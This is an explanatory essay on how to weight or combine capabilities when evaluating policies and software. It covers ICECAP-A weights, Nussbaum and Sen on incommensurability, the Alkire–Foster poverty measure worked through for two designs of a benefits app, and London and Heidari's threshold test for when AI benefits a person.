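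In a budget exercise, each expert divides a fixed number of points among the capabilities. Mascherini and Hoskins did this with 27 specialists to build an index of active citizenship, and took the median for each item. The result depends on who the experts are. The figures in the table might come from lawyers who handle appeals, whereas a panel of domestic violence workers would probably have given privacy more than ten points. Experts can also arrive at roughly equal weights, which is the simplest method. Chowdhury and Squire, who called equal weighting "obviously convenient but also universally considered to be wrong", asked development researchers around the world to weight the parts of the Human Development Index, and the average answer did not differ significantly from equal weights.

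Stated-preference weights come from the public. The sociologist Björn Halleröd weighted each item in a deprivation index by the proportion of people who regarded it as a necessity. A Belgian study found that respondents were reasonably good at separating what is necessary from what they own, which partly answers the worry that people call whatever they own a necessity. The objection that a majority may have little idea what a minority needs is harder to answer. In the example, only 30 per cent think that being able to find out why a claim failed is necessary, perhaps because most people have never had a claim refused.

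Schokkaert's method, published in 2007, derives the weights from reported life satisfaction without simply trusting each person's report. The researcher fits an equation across many people:

satisfaction = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + e

Each β measures how much satisfaction changes with one capability when the others stay the same, and e is everything else that affects a person's satisfaction. Schokkaert keeps the βs as weights and discards e, so a cheerful disposition can't cancel out a person's deprivation. This addresses the problem Sen illustrates with his example of the jolly disabled person.

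But the method removes only individual quirks. If most people who can't manage their claims have got used to it, their satisfaction will be close to everyone else's, so β₁ will be small and claiming will get little weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the question of whether capabilities weighted this way are still valuable in themselves or have become means to happiness.

Decancq and Lugo's survey includes two more methods. One takes weights from market prices, but few capabilities have a price. The other gives each person whatever weights make them look best off, to avoid imposing anyone else's idea of a good life. Suppliers would probably like their apps to be judged this way because it produces favourable scores, but the capability a person finds easiest to achieve may not be the one they value most.

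### How the public's choices became the ICECAP-A weights

ICECAP-A, the five-question capability questionnaire, uses weights from the British public. To obtain them, Flynn, Huynh and colleagues sent interviewers to randomly chosen addresses and got complete answers from 413 people (*Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument. Estimation of a UK General Population Tariff*, 2013).

Five questions with four possible answers each make 1,024 combinations, too many to ask about. Each person instead considered 16 imaginary lives and picked the best and worst thing about each. One life might combine high achievement with very little friendship. The more often people picked an answer as best, and the less often as worst, the higher its value. The researchers set the scale so that no capability in any area scores 0 and full capability in all five scores 1.

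| | None | Level 2 | Level 3 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | −0.001 | 0.101 | 0.192 | 0.222 |
| Attachment | −0.024 | 0.096 | 0.189 | 0.228 |
| Autonomy | 0.006 | 0.084 | 0.156 | 0.188 |
| Achievement | 0.021 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.181 |
| Enjoyment | −0.003 | 0.069 | 0.154 | 0.181 |

A person's score is the sum of five of these values, one from each row. The first step up from having no stability adds about 0.10, and the last adds only 0.03. The other rows have the same pattern, so a one-step gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has very little.

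The published weights are an average across two groups of respondents found in the analysis. The larger group, with 216 people, cared most about attachment, meaning love, friendship and support. The other 197 people cared most about stability, with autonomy a close second. The weights are therefore less favourable to people whose priorities differ from the average.

Suppose a health service can afford one of two products, and each would help the same number of people. A talking pill box would take blind people from no independence to independence in a few things. A befriending app would take lonely people from a little friendship to quite a lot. By the published weights, the pill box adds 0.077 per person and the app adds 0.093, so the service would choose the app. But if we recalculate the weights from the estimates for the second group alone, which is nearly half the sample, the pill box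 adds about 0.090 and the app 0.074, and the decision is reversed.

A sample of 413 might miss a smaller minority entirely. It would include very few people who are blind or can't read, and the interviewers could not include people who were too ill to take part or couldn't communicate in English. Flynn and colleagues recommend that future studies be much larger and deliberately recruit more people with low capability.

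Using only the affected people's weights would not fully solve the problem either. Lonelier respondents put less weight on attachment and more on stability and autonomy. Perhaps they had always cared less about company, or had stopped hoping for it. The study can't show which, because respondents answered only once. If they had stopped hoping, their own weights would make relieving their loneliness look less worthwhile. An evaluator should calculate the result with both sets of weights and find out why they differ before choosing between them.

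Researchers have since applied the British weights to people whom the survey was not designed to represent. *Predicting health-related quality of life (EQ-5D-5 L) and capability wellbeing (ICECAP-A)* uses them for people dependent on opiates. *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases* (2025) uses them for parents in China because China has no weights of its own. Flynn and colleagues, however, advise other countries to estimate their own weights.

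### Capabilities without a common scale

Nussbaum would reject all these methods for her ten central capabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she considers the ten incommensurable, meaning that they can't be traded off on a common scale. In her view, they therefore have no relative weights, and having plenty of one doesn't make up for lacking another. Nussbaum adds that when people lack something they are entitled to, they suffer a special kind of harm, because they are victims of injustice.

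This objection is especially strong for the office in Southgate, because the 50 people who gain a way to ask for a review may not include the 25 who lose their explanations. A weighted sum would offset one group's loss with the other group's gain, even though those who lost their explanations would get nothing in return.

Nussbaum's view that more of one capability can't make up for a lack of another is most convincing when the lack is serious. For people above her thresholds, the theory allows extra safety to make up for a slightly smaller choice of games, and it would be odd to rule that out.

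### Sen's ranges

Sen allows weights but doesn't think an evaluator has to agree on exact ones. Suppose an office is considering three versions of its app:

| | Can manage their own claims | Can keep their income private |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 70% | 40% |
| Version B | 60% | 60% |
| Version C | 50% | 55% |

B is better than C on both claiming and privacy, so ranking them needs no weights. If the weight on claiming is w and the weight on privacy is 1 − w, A is better than C whenever w is above 3/7, or about 0.43, and better than B whenever w is above 2/3. Suppose the people consulted choose different values of w, ranging from 0.5 to 0.8. They would all rank C last but disagree on whether A is better than B, so Sen would leave A and B unranked.

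The result is a partial ordering, a ranking that leaves some pairs undecided. Foster and Sen argued in 1997 that people can often agree on judgements without agreeing on a unique set of weights. How many pairs a range of weights leaves undecided depends partly on the data. If versions that are good for claiming are usually good for privacy too, even a wide range will rank most pairs.

Someone still has to choose the range of weights. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, start from an agreed minimum and maximum weight for each component, then test which comparisons hold for all weights within those limits. A range should be easier to agree on than exact weights, but a powerful group could still exclude a minority's view from it. If a few claimants hiding from violent relatives put w at 0.2, including their weight would leave the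 comparison between A and C undecided as well. It would be better to report that disagreement than to narrow the range to remove it.

### When somebody has to choose

One objection to Nussbaum and Sen is that the office has to release something. If it releases A instead of B, it has acted as if w were at least 2/3. On this view, people who refuse to set weights still use them without saying so.

The reply is right that the office can't avoid the consequences of choosing, but it doesn't follow that the office believes, or should believe, that the gain in claiming makes up for the loss of privacy. It may have released A because A was cheaper or would be easier to withdraw. The office can also choose between two unranked options without claiming that one is better.

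Nussbaum (2000), in *The Costs of Tragedy*, distinguishes two questions that such a choice can raise. The obvious question is "What shall we do?", and the tragic question is whether any of the available options is free from serious moral wrongdoing. Answering the tragic question won't tell the office which version to release, but it can lead people to ask how to prevent such choices in future. India's free school meals spared some parents a choice between their children's education and the family's income. For the benefits office, the equivalent might be a version D that accepts spoken answers through a headset and sends its replies as audio only the claimant can open. A favourable weighted score would give the office no reason to look for D, because the loss would already count as compensated.

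The law-review essay *Nussbaum: A Utilitarian Critique* objects that Nussbaum's theory offers no principled way to settle conflicts between people who are all below a threshold, even when one option would do far more good. It also argues that she relies on utilitarian reasoning in such cases without acknowledging it, and that her thresholds could require enormous spending on people who would benefit very little.

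The first objection seems right. If one version would leave a thousand people unable to claim and another would leave ten, the office needs a reason to prefer the second, and the tragic question doesn't provide one. But the office can accept that the number of people affected matters without accepting that the ten have been compensated. It could use a range of weights to make the choice, then record who is still below the threshold and what would help them.

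### Ravallion's quarrel with Alkire and Foster

The best-known dispute about weights concerns the Multidimensional Poverty Index, which the United Nations Development Programme adopted in 2010. The index scores each household on ten possible deprivations. Health, education and living standards each get a third of the weight, divided equally among their indicators. Each of the two health indicators therefore counts for a sixth, and each of the six living standards indicators counts for an eighteenth.

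In the UN poverty index, the death of a child has a weight of one sixth, while having a dirt floor, cooking with wood, and lacking goods such as a radio, phone or bicycle each have a weight of one eighteenth. Ravallion (2010), in *World Bank research director critiques the new UN poverty index*, pointed out that the death therefore counts the same as the other three combined. He complained that the index adds up "apples and oranges" without knowing their relative price. He preferred to measure each kind of deprivation separately, with the best data available for it, and to argue about trade-offs openly in each country.

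Ravallion found a similar problem in the Human Development Index. He calculated that, under its 2010 formula, an extra year of life expectancy was worth about 50 cents of national income per head in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the richest countries. The index's designers surely didn't intend this, but they had chosen the formula without working out the trade-offs it implied.

Alkire (2010), in *The co-creator of the UN's new Multidimensional Poverty Index*, replied that anyone could see the weights, a third for each category, propose better ones and recalculate. She quoted Sen's view that weights should "remain open to criticism and chastisement". Prices can't replace them, because there is no price for illiteracy or a child's death, and leaving such things out of a measure gives them no weight. Separate figures may show that 30 per cent of people are malnourished and 30 per cent of children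 are out of school, but they don't show whether the same families have both problems.

Alkire and Foster (2011), in *Understandings and Misunderstandings of Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, added that Ravallion's example counts against one set of weights, not their general method. A country can take its weights from public discussion, a national plan or its constitution, and then check whether reasonable changes to them would alter the conclusions. They also observed that economists tolerate strange trade-offs in ordinary poverty statistics. For example, if a poor person loses any amount of income while someone who isn't poor gains a little, the percentage of people in poverty stays the same.

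Alkire is right that the weights were public, but Ravallion's main point was that the trade-offs they implied were not. Few readers told that health counts for a third would work out how much a child's death counts relative to a dirt floor. The comparison with ordinary poverty statistics is also weaker than it looks, since calculating the percentage of people in poverty doesn't involve weighing a death against household goods. Alkire's point about overlapping problems is a good argument for collecting all the data from the same families. Researchers could then report how many families have a given pair of problems without weighting either.

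The benefits office should publish the rates of exchange as well as the weights. People can easily accept "Claiming has a weight of 0.5 and privacy 0.25" without much thought, but they are much more likely to argue if they read "We would let two people lose their privacy so that one more could claim."

### Weights nobody calls weights

Software teams set weights all the time, usually without publishing them. The simplest case is a single success metric. Alkire and Foster note that choosing one variable out of several amounts to giving it full weight and the others none. If a company judges every release of its messaging app by how many people open it each week, a trader's chance to recover a closed account counts only as far as it affects that number.

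A ranking objective is the quantity a program tries to maximize when it orders items. Suppose an app sorts posts by the predicted number of clicks plus ten times the predicted number of replies. The ten is a weight. Engineers might choose it by testing which value brings people back most often, which resembles Schokkaert's method with return visits in place of life satisfaction. The evidence that people adapt to what they have applies here too, and return visits are a worse measure of how someone's life is going than life satisfaction is.

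The order of a backlog, a team's list of work still to do, also contains weights, and they can be very hard to find. Suppose a team ranks three proposals by how many more people could claim and by how much time they would save, and then averages the two ranks:

| Proposal | More people able to claim | Rank | Seconds saved per claim | Rank | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken answers | 50 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
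| Saved drafts | 2 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Faster login | 0 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 2 |

All three backlog items tie. They would still tie if spoken answers helped only three people, or 5,000, because ranks show only the order of the items, not how far apart they are. Ravallion makes this criticism of a World Bank index that averaged countries' ranks on ten measures of how easy it was to do business. Nobody could readily say how much of one measure made up for another. The faster login will probably be built first, since it takes an afternoon, and Joel will still need his cousin's help.

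## Combining several capabilities into one comparison

Economists have methods for comparing countries and households that start from the figures instead of ranks, and an evaluator can use them to compare two designs of the benefits app. These methods still depend on weights, and the best of them also requires a second choice that can matter as much as the weights.

### The Human Development Index and its change of formula

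The Human Development Index, which Sen helped to develop, combines a country's life expectancy, education and income per head. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) first rescales each of these to a number between 0 and 1, using the logarithm of income so that an extra $1,000 counts for more in a poor country. Call the three numbers L, E and Y. Until 2010 the index was their arithmetic mean, and since then it has been their geometric mean:

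old index = (L + E + Y) / 3

new index = (L × E × Y)^(1/3)

According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, UNDP changed the index's formula because the old one treated the three dimensions as perfect substitutes. Under the old formula, a country scoring 0.9 on education, 0.9 on income and 0.3 on health gets 0.70, the same as a country scoring 0.7 on all three. The new formula gives the first country 0.62 and leaves the second at 0.70, so good schools and high incomes no longer fully make up for early deaths. Herrero, Martínez and Villar (2010) had proposed the same change in *Improving the Measurement of Human Development*, a research paper for UNDP.

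The geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean, and the gap grows as the three numbers become more unequal. Easterly and Freschi complained that switching to the geometric mean made Africa look much worse than it should. One of the people behind the switch replied, in NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, that critics should judge a formula by its principles, not by which region it favours. NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) then applied both formulas to the same data. The change of formula alone considerably lowered the scores of the least developed countries, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa. The reply is right about how to judge a formula, but the principle that dimensions are imperfect substitutes doesn't determine how large the penalty for imbalance should be.

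Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, calls the new mean arguably the most significant measurement innovation in UNDP's 2010 report, but objects to it. Raising L from 0.50 to 0.51 adds about 0.005 to the index of a country where E and Y are both 0.9, but only about 0.002 where they are both 0.3. The same improvement in life expectancy therefore counts about twice as much in the richer and better-educated country, whereas the old formula counted it equally in both.

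A more basic problem for someone evaluating software is that both formulas average each dimension over the whole population before combining the dimensions. Like the separate figures that Alkire criticized, they therefore can't show whether the same people lack several capabilities.

### The Alkire–Foster method, step by step

Sabina Alkire and James Foster reverse the order. Their method combines the capabilities within each person's life first, and only then combines the people. As Alkire and Foster (2011), in *Counting and multidimensional poverty measurement*, explain, it uses two kinds of cutoff, one within each dimension and one across them. The steps are:

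1. Decide whose deprivations to count. These are usually a person's or a household's, but OPHI's *Technical introduction to the AF Method* also allows for schools, clinics and districts. (OPHI is the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative, which Alkire directs.)
2. Set a threshold for each capability. Write 1 for everyone below it and 0 for everyone else.
3. Give each capability a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
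4. Add up the weights of each person's deprivations to get their deprivation score, which lies between 0 and 1.
5. Choose a second cutoff, k. Everyone whose score is k or more counts as poor.
6. Work out the headcount, H, which is the share of people who are poor.
7. Work out the intensity, A, which is the average deprivation score of the poor.
8. Multiply the two to get the adjusted headcount: M0 = H × A.

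The cutoff k replaces a choice between two older rules. The union rule counts anyone with at least one deprivation as poor, while the intersection rule counts only people with every deprivation. On a long list, the union rule may count nearly everybody and the intersection rule almost nobody, but the evaluator can set k anywhere between them. The evaluator has to defend the choice of k, along with the list, the thresholds and the weights. *The Alkire-Foster Counting Methodology* points out that designing a particular measure involves value judgements.

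H alone would be simpler to explain, but it doesn't change when a person who is already poor loses another capability, whereas M0 goes up because that person's score goes up. This property of M0 is called "dimensional monotonicity", and Alkire and Foster (2009) cited it when they called M0 a natural choice in a memo to Coneval, the Mexican agency that evaluates social policy.

M0 also suits questionnaires because it uses only whether each answer falls below the threshold. The answers "easily", "with difficulty" and "not at all" have an order, but the two steps between them may not be the same size. Alkire and Foster add that M0 can serve as a measure of unfreedom, but this holds only if a 1 means that the person lacks an option, not just that they haven't done something.

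Because M0 uses only ones and zeros, it ignores how far below a threshold someone is. A person who needs two hours to report a change of income and a person who can't report it at all may both get a 1. Alkire and Foster have a related measure that includes the size of each shortfall, but it needs data with a meaningful zero, such as minutes or money. *Measuring the depth of multidimensional poverty with ordinal data* (2026) proposes a method for data without one, borrowed partly from work on fuzzy sets, that judges the depth of a deprivation by a person's position in a reference distribution. Most poverty indices still rely on ordered answers and leave depth out.

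### The global Multidimensional Poverty Index

UNDP and OPHI use the method, with a k of one third, for the Multidimensional Poverty Index, whose weights Ravallion complained about. *The global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) 2025* (Alkire, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) sets out the thresholds. For instance, a household is deprived in schooling if no eligible member has completed six years of it, and in drinking water if the round-trip walk to safe water takes at least 30 minutes.

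Suppose a household has a child who isn't attending school, which counts for one sixth. It also has no electricity, a dirt floor and a wood fire for cooking, which count for one eighteenth each. Its score is exactly one third, so everyone in it counts as poor. A second household has electricity, but it has a dirt floor, cooks on a wood fire and has lost a child in the past five years. Its score is five eighteenths, or about 28 per cent. The index classes its members as "vulnerable" to poverty, a label for scores from 20 per cent up to the cutoff, and leaves them out of H, A and M0.

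A comparison between Tanzania and Senegal shows what intensity adds:

| | Headcount (H) | Intensity (A) | M0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania, 2022 | 47.2% | 46.9% | 0.221 |
| Senegal, 2023 | 45.1% | 50.2% | 0.226 |

Tanzania has the larger share of poor people, but poor people in Senegal have more deprivations on average, so Senegal has the higher M0. Both figures come from sample surveys, and the gap of 0.005 may be just sampling error.

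UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) covers 108 countries with 6.3 billion people. Of these people, 1.2 billion (18.9 per cent) are poor, and more than half of the poor are children. In sub-Saharan Africa, 51.4 per cent of people are poor.

The number of poor people rose for the first time since the index began, by 51.5 million on a like-for-like basis, according to UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026). Of that increase, 15.8 million came from applying old poverty rates to updated population estimates in 95 countries that had no new survey, so it isn't new evidence about people's lives. The rest reflects changes in poverty rates and populations, and differences in which indicators the surveys covered. In Angola and Zambia, the share of people in poverty fell but the number rose, because the population grew faster than the poverty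 rate fell. The same could happen at a benefits office with a growing caseload, so it should report both the share and the number of claimants who are deprived.

The index often gives a different poverty rate from income measures. Alkire, Nogales and Ouagague (2026), in *Beyond a single metric*, compared its rates with those based on the World Bank's line of $3 a day in 40 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. The two rates were within 10 percentage points of each other in only 12 countries. The multidimensional rate was higher by 12 to 54 points in 16 countries, and the income rate was higher by 10 to 39 points in the other 12.

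The index's treatment of households would be a bad model for software. The surveys collect most of their data by household, so the index treats members of a household alike. If one person has six years of schooling, nobody there counts as deprived in schooling. Alkire, Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that this conceals differences within families. If Joel lived with his cousin, who can read, a benefits index built the same way would record that Joel could manage his claim and miss that he had lost his privacy by asking for help.

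### Measures of digital poverty

The global index contains very little about digital life. A phone and a computer are two of eight small possessions in its assets indicator. A household that owns a phone and a bicycle is not deprived in assets, even if its members can use the phone only for calls.

Early work on digital poverty also focused on goods. *Digital Poverty*, which helped introduce the term, defined it as a lack of goods and services based on information technology. Appoldt and Musizvingoza (2025), in *Europe can't end poverty if it ignores digital poverty*, also include skills, access and a supportive environment, and argue that a connection alone is not a capability. They object that the European Union's index of digital performance uses averages. A country where 90 per cent of people have fast internet looks successful, even if 30 per cent of its low-income households can't afford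 it. They want an index with explicit minimum thresholds and a headline rate that governments can break down by place and group. M0 would fit, though they don't propose it by name.

A digital-poverty index that follows all eight steps is hard to find. The nearest thing is probably a general poverty index with digital items in it, which researchers calculated by the Alkire–Foster method for 128 households in rural Oaxaca, Mexico. Other projects supply some of the parts:

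- Thresholds. In Britain, researchers asked members of the public what a household needs for a minimum digital standard of living. The definition in Good Things Foundation's *Developing a New Benchmark* includes internet access, equipment, skills and support, but also being able to communicate and take up opportunities. It began with urban households with children, so it would need extending before anyone applied it to Joel.
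- Data on individuals. Budini, D'Agostino and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Poverty in Italy*, measure devices and connections, access to them, and digital skills among people aged 6 to 19, using four years of a national survey. The framework they started from also includes motivation and support, but they had to leave both out because the large surveys have no suitable indicators. An index without support can't distinguish a child who has somebody to ask from one who hasn't.
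- Indicators for software. CGIAR's *Multidimensional Digital Inclusiveness Index*, which draws on the capability approach, rates digital tools for farming. *MDII (Multidimensional Digital Inclusiveness Index)* describes 90 indicators in seven dimensions, including accessibility, usability and governance.

CGIAR's index rates the tool, while the Alkire–Foster method scores people. A tool could do well on most of the index's 90 indicators and still leave the same few farmers with nothing, so an evaluator of the benefits app could take indicators from the index but should record the results for each user.

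### Two designs of the benefits app

Suppose the office is choosing between two designs. Design A decides most claims automatically and pays quickly, but it sends refusals in legal English and has no helpline. Design B gives everyone a clerk who explains decisions, but it requires documents that many people can't produce, and the clerk calls people back on a number that their relatives may answer.

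The evaluator has chosen four capabilities, always listed in this order: obtaining support, understanding and contesting a decision, keeping matters private, and getting human help. Five people try practice claims with both designs. For each capability, a person scores 1 if deprived and 0 if not.

| User | Design A | Lacks under A | Design B | Lacks under B | Which design dominates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
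| 1 | 0101 | Contest, human help | 1000 | Support | Neither |
| 2 | 0100 | Contest | 1010 | Support, privacy | Neither |
| 3 | 0101 | Contest, human help | 0010 | Privacy | Neither |
| 4 | 1111 | All four | 1010 | Support, privacy | B |
| 5 | 0000 | Nothing | 1000 | Support | A |

For user 4, who is in much the same position as Joel, B is as good as A on every capability and better on two. For user 5, A is as good as B on every capability and better on one. The other three would each exchange one kind of deprivation for another. User 2 lacks only one capability under A and two under B, but A still doesn't dominate, because B provides the capability that A takes away. So neither design dominates overall, and the office can't rank them without further judgement.

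The office first tries equal weights of 0.25 with k = 0.5, so a person counts as poor if they lack at least two of the four capabilities. Then somebody points out that people use a benefits app mainly to get money. The office recalculates with a weight of 0.55 on obtaining support and 0.15 on each of the others, keeping k at 0.5. The table shows each person's deprivation score, with the scores that count as poor in bold. It uses the full word "intensity" instead of the symbol A to avoid confusion with Design A.

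| User | Design A, equal weights | Design B, equal weights | Design A, 0.55 on support | Design B, 0.55 on support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.50** | 0.25 | 0.30 | **0.55** |
| 2 | 0.25 | **0.50** | 0.15 | **0.70** |
| 3 | **0.50** | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 4 | **1.00** | **0.50** | **1.00** | **0.70** |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | **0.55** |
| Headcount | 3/5 = 0.60 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
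| Intensity | 2.00/3 = 0.67 | 1.00/2 = 0.50 | 1.00/1 = 1.00 | 2.50/4 = 0.625 |
| M0 | **0.40** | **0.20** | **0.20** | **0.50** |

A lower M0 is better, since it means less deprivation. With equal weights, B does better, scoring 0.20 to A's 0.40. When the same answers are scored with the heavier weight on support, A does better, scoring 0.20 to B's 0.50.

Each calculation also contains a judgement that the office might not notice. With equal weights, users 1 and 5 don't count as poor under Design B, even though they can't obtain support, because they lack only that one capability. If support has a weight of 0.55, anyone who can't obtain it counts as poor, but someone who lacks all three of the other capabilities scores only 0.45 and doesn't count. The result then depends only on whether people can obtain support.

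### Where the ranking switches

Trying a few more weights shows how easily B can lose its lead. In the next table, the weight on support varies, and the other three capabilities split the rest equally. The last two columns use the union rule, which counts every deprivation, with no cutoff to exclude the smaller scores.

| Weight on support | A, k = 0.5 | B, k = 0.5 | A, every deprivation | B, every deprivation |
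|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

With the cutoff k at 0.5, the ranking switches as soon as the weight on support goes above 0.25. Users 1 and 3 score exactly 0.5 under Design A with equal weights. If support gets even slightly more weight, and contesting and human help get slightly less, both users fall below the cutoff and M0 for Design A drops from 0.40 to 0.20. The large gap under equal weights, where one design had half the deprivation of the other, therefore depended on two users who scored exactly at the cutoff.

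Counting every deprivation removes the sudden drop. Under Design B, three more people lack support than under Design A. Adding up the other three capabilities, B has five fewer deprivations: four fewer in contesting and three fewer in human help, but two more in privacy. If w is the weight on support, each of the other weights is (1 − w)/3, and the two designs are equal when

3w = 5 × (1 − w)/3

which gives w = 5/14, or about 0.36. Below that, B is better, and above it A is.

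The figure of 0.36 assumes that the other three capabilities have equal weights. If privacy counts for more, A does better, because B is worse for privacy. For example, with weights of 0.30 on support, 0.40 on privacy and 0.15 on each of the other two, A wins easily even though support's weight is below 0.36. People hiding from violent relatives might well choose such weights.

If the list contains minor items, the union rule counts a person with one small difficulty as poor, which is why the global index uses a k of one third. But the cutoff should not decide a close comparison unless the office has a reason for it that it would defend to the people just below it. The office should at least try several values. With equal weights, B wins at every possible k, so any preference for A must come from the weights rather than the cutoff.

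A cutoff also affects what a team chooses to fix. Suppose the office has released Design B and judges the team by M0, with equal weights and k = 0.5. Protecting user 2's privacy takes that user below the cutoff and halves M0, from 0.20 to 0.10. Enabling user 5 to obtain support, the only capability they lack, leaves M0 at 0.20. A team that wants to lower M0 quickly will look for users who only just meet the cutoff.

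### What to publish

The table of users and capabilities is the most useful thing the office can publish. Readers who disagree with the weights can replace them, and readers who reject weights can see which capabilities each user lacks. In a real evaluation with hundreds of users, the office could give the number of people with each pair of patterns, such as "0101 under A and 1000 under B". It should merge the rarest patterns, because a person with an unusual combination of difficulties might be recognisable, which would compromise their ability to keep matters private, one of the four capabilities.

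M0 helps with this because an evaluator can break it down by capability. The evaluator takes the share of all users who are both poor and deprived in each capability, multiplies it by that capability's weight, and adds up the results. For Design A, the shares are 0.2 for support, 0.6 for contesting, 0.2 for privacy and 0.6 for human help, so with equal weights of a quarter, M0 is 0.40. Contesting and human help each account for 37.5 per cent of the total, so a team improving Design A would start with the refusal letters and the missing helpline. User 2 can't contest a decision either, but the cutoff excludes them from these figures. The office should therefore also print the uncensored shares, which count every deprived user. Four of the five users can't contest decisions under A, and four of the five can't obtain support under B.

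The office should also agree on a range of weights before seeing the results, then test the ranking across that range. If the people consulted would put between 0.20 and 0.30 on support and divide the rest equally, B is better throughout when every deprivation counts. If their range runs from 0.30 to 0.50, the office should report that the ranking depends on the weights and give the switching point. It can explain that B leaves three more people without support but removes five other deprivations. With only five users, one person more or less could move the switching point a long way, so a real report would need a larger sample and a margin of error.

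Finally, the report should identify who loses from the chosen design, because M0 offsets one person's loss against another's gain. If the office replaces Design A with Design B, user 4 gains an explanation of decisions and a clerk to talk to. Users 1, 2 and 5 can no longer obtain support, although user 5 could do everything before. The office could keep Design A's application route open for those three while it works on the documents that Design B requires.

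## A formal test that uses thresholds and no weights

In *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), the philosopher Alex John London and the computer scientist Hoda Heidari propose a test for when an AI system benefits somebody. They point out that roughly half the published frameworks for ethical AI don't mention benefit. Their test assesses each affected person separately, so unlike M0, it doesn't let one person's gains offset another's losses. It also never adds one capability to another.

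### The model, one symbol at a time

London and Heidari start from Sen's notation, in which a person has resources x, a way of using them f, and the resulting functionings b. They then separate out two things that affect the result. The first is c, a list of the person's characteristics, such as eyesight, strong legs or being able to read. (Sen used the same letter for something else.) The second is s, a list of relevant social conditions, such as whether there is a library nearby. The formula becomes

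b = f(x; s, c)

As before, Q is the person's capability set, which contains every life they can reach by choosing among the resources available to them, X, and the ways of using those resources, F. They cannot choose s or c.

The model's first departure from Sen is to give social conditions their own symbol, s. A reading course for Joel would now change c, and a rule allowing people to claim by phone would change s. An "interaction" is anything a person or an AI system does that changes X, c or s. The model therefore covers people who are affected by a system but don't use it, such as a job-seeker whose application a program filters out.

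The next piece is θ, a list of the minimum levels of basic capabilities to which a person is entitled. London and Heidari suggest Nussbaum's ten capabilities for this purpose. For any life b, r(b) gives the level of each basic capability in that life. The lives that reach every minimum make up a smaller set:

Q* = {b in Q : r(b) ≥ θ}

One list is ≥ another when it is at least as high on every item, so a life with nine excellent levels and one below the minimum is outside Q*.

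The last piece is the person's own view of a good life. For each life, v(b) lists a rating for each of the person's goals, such as career and family. This is the second departure from Sen's version, which gave each life a single number. London and Heidari object that many people don't think all their goals fit on one scale, and that some followers of Kant think it is wrong even to represent certain interests as things that can be traded off. They want v to reflect a person's considered plans, and use a separate symbol, u, for passing preferences.

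Without weights, one life is better than another only if it dominates the other. M is the set of lives in Q that no other life in Q dominates, judged by v. Some lives in M may fall outside Q*, as when someone who could take time off damages their health by working very long hours at a job they love.

### When an interaction is permissible and when it helps

A dash marks a set as it stands after the interaction. London and Heidari give two necessary conditions for a permissible interaction:

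1. Q*′ is not empty.
2. For every b in M, there is a b′ in Q′ with v(b′) ≥ v(b).

In words, the person must still be able to choose at least one life that reaches every threshold. For each of their best lives, they must also still be able to choose that life or one at least as good on every goal.

The first condition applies to people who already had such a life. It requires only that Q* not become empty, because thresholds define a social minimum and don't measure how well someone's life is going. A person might reasonably give up some adequate lives for something they want more. If the interaction takes away a life that matters to them, it should fail the second condition. For people whose Q* is already empty, London and Heidari add only that the interaction must not further reduce their access to basic capabilities.

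Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system beneficial. For that, London and Heidari give two sufficient conditions, either of which is enough:

- **Improving real freedom:** for every b in Q* there is a b′ in Q*′ with r(b′) ≥ r(b), and for some b in Q* there is a b′ in Q*′ with r(b′) > r(b).
- **Advancing life plans:** for every b in M there is a b′ in Q′ with v(b′) ≥ v(b), and for some b in M there is a b′ in Q′ with v(b′) > v(b).

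Here, > means the first list dominates the second. The first kind of benefit gives people more of the basic capabilities without lowering any they could already have. Software that plans aid routes after an earthquake could do this. The second kind gives them a better way to pursue their own goals, as when a small business owner who can't afford a programmer uses AI to build a website.

London and Heidari class lesser gains as "weak" benefits, such as being able to play music on a smart speaker without picking up a phone. Almost any product gives somebody a weak benefit, so a supplier can truthfully advertise one that makes no real difference to most customers' lives.

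### A monitor in Ruth's home

Suppose Ruth is 81, lives alone and has had two falls. To keep the example small, count two basic capabilities, bodily health and control over her environment, each with a threshold of 5 out of 10. Ruth has two goals, gardening and privacy, and three ways of living are open to her:

| Life open to Ruth now | Health | Control | Gardening | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
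| At home | 6 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| At her daughter's house | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| In a care home | 8 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

All three lives reach both thresholds, so all are in Q*. Judged by Ruth's goals, living at home and living at her daughter's each dominate the care home, and neither dominates the other, so M contains both.

Ruth's son wants to install a monitor that sends him video. She could then garden alone, because he would notice if she fell, but he would also see everyone who visits her. The alternatives are a monitor she can switch off and a pendant with a button that calls for help.

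| Change | Health and control at home | Gardening and privacy at home | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Advances her plans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor always on | 7, 6 | 6, 4 | Passes | Fails | No |
| Monitor with a switch | 7, 6 on; 6, 8 off | 6, 4 on; 4, 9 off | Passes | Passes | No |
| Pendant | 7, 8 | 6, 9 | Passes | Passes | Yes |

The always-on monitor leaves Ruth above both thresholds. But it fails the second condition, because no life now open to her has at least 4 for gardening and 9 for privacy. The extra gardening doesn't make up for the lost privacy.

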